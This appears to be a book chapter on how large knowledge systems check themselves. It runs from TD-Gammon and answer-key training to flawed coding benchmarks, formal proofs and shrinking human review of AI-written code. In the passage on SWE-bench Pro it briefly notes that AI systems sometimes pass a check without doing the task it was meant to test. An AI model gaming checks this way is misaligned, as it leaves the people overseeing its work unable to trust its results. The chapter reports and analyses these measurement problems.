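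Fikes and Garvey (2020) report in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that between 25% and 100% of the content of the knowledge bases came from existing libraries, depending on the application and the engineer. The teams built their knowledge bases at about 10,000 statements a year. If all 10,000 had been new, a team would have needed another 90,000 from a library to reach 100,000 in a year.

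The programme therefore supports Lenat's claim that engineers can reuse much of what others have written, at least for some tasks. SRI's much lower figure in Project Halo suggests that the amount they can reuse depends on how closely the library matches the new subject. The reuse rate measures how much writing the engineers avoided, but it doesn't show whether the borrowed statements were true.

### Experts who write their own rules

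In the DARPA programme, as later in Project Halo, the knowledge engineers didn't know enough about the subject and the experts didn't know how to write formal rules. In 2000 DARPA started Rapid Knowledge Formation, which aimed to let experts build, test and correct a knowledge base themselves. Its evaluations used a biology textbook and then plans for military action.

In one evaluation, four biologists took a short course and then each encoded a section of a college textbook on cell biology. They used SHAKEN, a tool developed by SRI's team that let them assemble diagrams from ready-made components instead of writing formal statements. Another biologist judged the resulting answers mostly correct. Fikes and Garvey call the results inconclusive but think they raise the possibility that a few thousand general components would be enough to describe almost any mechanism or process. If so, a general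 knowledge base could be useful even if it were much smaller than Cyc.

Experts had more trouble when they had to write rules. Russ (2003) reports in *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF* that experts using KRAKEN, another of the programme's tools, each entered only about five to seven rules during the second year's evaluation. By comparison, Ontoprise's chemistry knowledge base had 345 formal statements, not counting the rules for explanations. Russ took the low number of rules as a sign that experts found them difficult to write, though it does not measure their quality.

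He proposed that experts supply examples instead and let a program work out the rule. In one of his tests, the correct rule was that military forces can use any road with a hard surface at least 4 metres wide. The program was given a set of made-up roads and produced a rule with seven conditions. One condition limited the road's width to 6 metres, because none of the examples was wider. The rule would have rejected a usable road 7 metres wide.

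Russ then had the program delete any condition that did not help exclude an unsuitable road. This left only the hard surface and the minimum width of 4 metres, which was exactly right. But deleting conditions cannot correct a necessary condition that has the wrong number. In a test about airfields, a runway had to be at least 60 feet wide, but the program's full rule required at least 75. Russ expected experts to refine such rules, so they would still need to recognise a bad one.

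### A test that would separate the two predictions

Project Halo and the DARPA evaluations are good evidence about why knowledge bases fail soon after people build them, but they provide little evidence about what happens after years of maintenance. Vulcan did not let the teams change their systems before the exam, so nobody had to repair one part of a knowledge base without damaging another, as XCON's maintainers did every day.

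Project Halo also compared three teams with different staff, languages and exam techniques. A better test of Lenat's prediction would take one specialist program that can run by itself and connect it to general knowledge bases of increasing size, perhaps 10,000, 100,000 and a million statements. Each version would answer the same unseen questions, some within the specialist subject and some just outside it.

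The graders should count wrong answers that become right separately from right answers that become wrong. Suppose that adding 90,000 general statements corrects 90 answers out of 1,000 but spoils 80 others. The total score rises by only one percentage point, even though 170 answers changed. Lenat's view implies that corrected answers will increasingly outnumber spoiled ones as the knowledge base grows, while Sutton's implies that spoiled answers will catch up once the base is too large for its maintainers to check.

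The test would also have to run for several years, with new questions each year on a subject that keeps changing. If every version had the same number of maintainers, the results would show whether the largest base stayed accurate or slowly got worse. A single exam cannot show this, because the maintainers might check the new statements carefully once but be unable to keep doing so.

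## Does self-checking remove the limit on size?

A system that could find its own errors could keep growing after people stopped understanding it. Sutton expected self-verification to make this possible. One of his examples in 2001 was TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that improved its own scoring of positions.

### How TD-Gammon corrected itself

TD-Gammon is a *neural network*, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers instead of written rules. It estimates each side's chances of winning from a given position. To choose a move, it scores the position that each legal move would produce and picks the move with the best score.

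Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains how he trained it by making it play both sides of one game after another. After each move, the program compares its estimate for the old position with its estimate for the new one. The new estimate should be slightly better, because the game is one move closer to its end, so the program shifts the old estimate towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (next estimate − old estimate)

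Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. After the last move, the program uses the actual result instead of the next estimate. Suppose the program plays the same game three times, each time passing through positions A, B and C to a win, which counts as 1. All the estimates start at 0.5, and α is 0.5, which is much larger than a real program would use.

| After game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
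| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The effect of the win moves back one position per game, much as rewards moved back along Holland's chains of rules. (Tesauro's version is faster, because each correction also changes the estimates for earlier positions.)

Comparing successive estimates would be useless without the final result of the game. A network that gave every position a 50% chance of winning would always produce consistent estimates without having learned anything about backgammon. In expert-system terms, comparing the estimates is a form of consistency checking, and the result of the game validates them.

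At first the network played at random, and its games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a network given only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from games between experts. Tesauro then added features that people had designed for Neurogammon, such as the strength of a blockade, and the new program played far better than every earlier one. Its latest version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

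TD-Gammon therefore still benefited from human knowledge, but people did not have to get that knowledge exactly right. Training could reduce the influence of a misleading feature, whereas a bad rule in XCON stayed until somebody removed it.

Robertie still saw minor errors in the endgame and in the use of the doubling cube, which lets players raise the stakes. Tesauro had left the cube out of training and added a formula from the 1970s afterwards, so the cube errors fit Sutton's principle. The endgame errors don't fit it, because the program had practised endgames in every game it played.

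DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) extended self-play to chess, shogi and Go. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search looks ahead from the suggested moves and usually finds better ones, and training shifts the network's suggestions towards them. Training also compares the estimate for each position with the result of the game. AlphaZero therefore tests its scoring as well as its choice of moves, which Deep Blue could not do.

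Nobody wrote or checked the knowledge about particular positions that TD-Gammon and AlphaZero use. TD-Gammon's network was small, so it provides little evidence about a limit on size, but AlphaZero's had millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody had to read them to improve it.

Games suit this method unusually well. The rules determine what each move does and who has won, a computer can play a whole game quickly, and a bad move harms nobody. TD-Gammon trained on 200,000 games, more than twice the number of computer orders that XCON had reportedly processed by 1986. A factory had to build the computers in those orders before anyone could be sure that the parts fitted. In medicine, a program might wait months for each result, and its mistakes would harm patients.

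### Do language models refute the principle?

Large language models are very large knowledge systems by any ordinary measure, and they learned from text that nobody had tested statement by statement. Sutton's *Verification, The Key to AI* implies that nobody could build a system that large unless it checked its own knowledge. Language models also answer a huge range of questions that their builders never foresaw, the kind of question on which MYCIN and the chemistry programs in Project Halo failed.

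As Patel pointed out to Sutton, training does test language models, because it corrects them when they predict the wrong next word. Each test takes little compute, and there are trillions of them. Where sources disagree, a model can learn which answer is more common, and that answer is often true.

But a model can pass this test by predicting a false statement that many people have written. The test is also weak for facts that rarely appear in the text, because a plausible invention may fit the patterns in the text almost as well as the truth. Citations are one example. The research organisation Epoch AI tested a Google model that had performed at bronze-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the model several times cited sources that did not exist or did not contain the result it attributed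 to them. A model can learn from text what a citation looks like, but it has to look up a source to find out whether the source exists.

A model can sometimes notice a mistake by rereading its own work. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* found that another 2025 model caught some but not all of its mistakes. Newer models are much better at mathematics, but a model checking its own work still has no outside result to compare it with, such as the final score in backgammon.

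Sutton's argument limits the size of a system only if its builders insist on finding its faults. Developers of language models released systems they knew contained many errors and left users to discover them. Language models therefore show that people can build a large system without self-verification, although the models' errors support the claim that such a system will be unreliable.

### Training on answers that a program can mark

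Developers now also train language models on problems where a program can mark the answer. In one common form of this training:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A program marks each attempt by comparing the final answer with an answer key, running tests on a piece of code or checking a formal proof.
3. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in unsuccessful attempts less likely.

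Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Each successful attempt is 0.75 above the average, so training makes it much more likely, while each failure is 0.25 below and becomes slightly less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

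The answer key serves the same purpose as the game's result did for TD-Gammon. People may supply the key, but they don't have to read the model's reasoning or tell it how to solve the problem. But a program that marks only the final answer will also reward correct answers reached by luck or by errors that cancel out.

Early in 2025, there was reason to doubt that a model that improves on problems a program can mark also improves on problems no program can mark. The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses o3-mini, an OpenAI model that excelled at a competition whose answers are whole numbers, and argues that such competitions usually call for quite different skills from other mathematics. Epoch AI likewise found Grok 4 among the best models at the time on proofs from challenging school competitions, but thought it had much room to improve on proofs in general.

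Later results suggest that the gap has narrowed. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model wrote full proofs for the Olympiad but gave no answer to the sixth problem. Two of its developers explained to Scientific American why leaving the problem unanswered was a major step towards stopping models from inventing answers. In 2026, First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians, gave AI systems research problems that require a complete argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, two or three referees marked the answers to each of the ten problems in the second batch and recorded whether the faults were mathematical mistakes or inadequate citations.

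These results show that models can now attempt work that no answer key covers. They don't show how much of this ability came from automatically marked training, because the models also differed in size, data and other training. The results also come from mathematics, where proofs are similar to the problems a program can mark. To measure the effect on legal or medical advice, experts would have to mark advice from the same model before and after such training, without knowing which version gave it.

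### Faults in the answer keys

If an answer key gives 12 when the right answer is 14, training on it will make correct answers less likely. Answer keys contain such mistakes surprisingly often, even when experts have checked them.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the 350 very hard mathematics problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June, after human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

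SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. Three experts had reviewed each of its 500 problems before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The audit left out problems that the model solved consistently, so the proportion in the full set may well be lower, but these 82 alone make up 16% of it.

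Many of the tests were too strict. In one problem, the model had to make a program read a particular kind of annotation. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem never mentioned, so a model could write a working solution and still fail. Other tests covered more than the problem described. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that had also fixed two other faults.

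OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the collection's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were so lenient that incomplete repairs passed. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least 10% of the tasks must be broken ones that these models passed. Systems also sometimes pass a check without doing the task it was meant to test.

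These collections measure models, but the tests that developers use in training presumably have similar faults. Menzies's recursive maintenance problem then applies here too, since the knowledge used for checking also has to be checked. AI systems can help with this. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher then made the final judgement, counting 200 as broken. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks counted 249. The biggest difference was over lenient tests, which the engineers identified as the most common problem in 9.4% of all the tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

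This still required a lot of human work. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. At that rate, 100,000 tasks would need 500,000 reviews. Self-checking lets a model learn far more than people can read, but people still have to maintain the tests, and they can monitor only a limited number of them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proofs go furthest towards removing this limit. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes out a proof in full detail, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The program needs no answer key, and it checks every step equally strictly, however long the proof is.

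People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never below zero, which would mislead anyone thinking of ordinary subtraction. But a statement is usually much shorter than its proof and so easier to check, like the engineers' rule that every part must have a place.

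Writing a formal proof can take a huge amount of work. Epoch AI describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result nobody had formalised. Other proofs are easier to formalise. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said a model took about 88 hours to develop its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

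In August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results. It explains in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped formalise the proofs in Lean and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

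OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. It also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two used. A complete formal proof could not have contained the wrong sign, because the step that depended on it would have failed. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the mistake, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI.

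Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is a very low rate, but it depends on how much people had checked as well as how much was wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. A full review with two or three referees per manuscript, as in First Proof, would require 1,444 to 2,166 reports.

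Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked ChatGPT about the results, and its answer described at least one of the best-known as a "serious hallucination". That answer needs checking too, so it does not prove the result wrong. A formal proof would settle whether the argument works, although it might not help anyone understand it.

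More and more papers need this attention. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Most of that use may be minor, since only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Code that fewer people read

Software companies face the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers at a company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output here means *pull requests*, proposed changes to the company's code that a colleague would normally review.

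Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then AI had written about 90% of them, according to the company's labels. The developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so He and colleagues are less certain how much of the increase AI caused. Their main estimate is that AI increased the number of pull requests by a factor of about 1.5.

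The total number of pull requests grew faster than the number of people who reviewed them, and the company turned to automatic review:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
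| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume three times as large.

Elsewhere, human review of AI-written code varies widely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing, and these went through faster and with less scrutiny than core members' pull requests.

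*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source projects related to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by another person stayed at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower where there were signs of AI use, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A few very productive contributors may therefore account for much of the unreviewed code.

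At the company He and colleagues studied, the decline in human review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The company accepted 85% of pull requests, down only slightly from 91%, and the share that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same. Over two years, the code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines. If size depended on people reading every change, growth should have slowed or failures become more common.

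But the acceptance rate is weak evidence, because lenient reviewers accept more. An AI reviewer also differs from the self-verification Sutton had in mind, since it may judge the code without learning what happens when customers use it. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices it is wrong, so a fault like the one in the amiodarone alert, which went unnoticed for more than three years, would not have appeared in these figures. He and colleagues also caution that their measures do not cover defects, service failures or code that will be hard to maintain.
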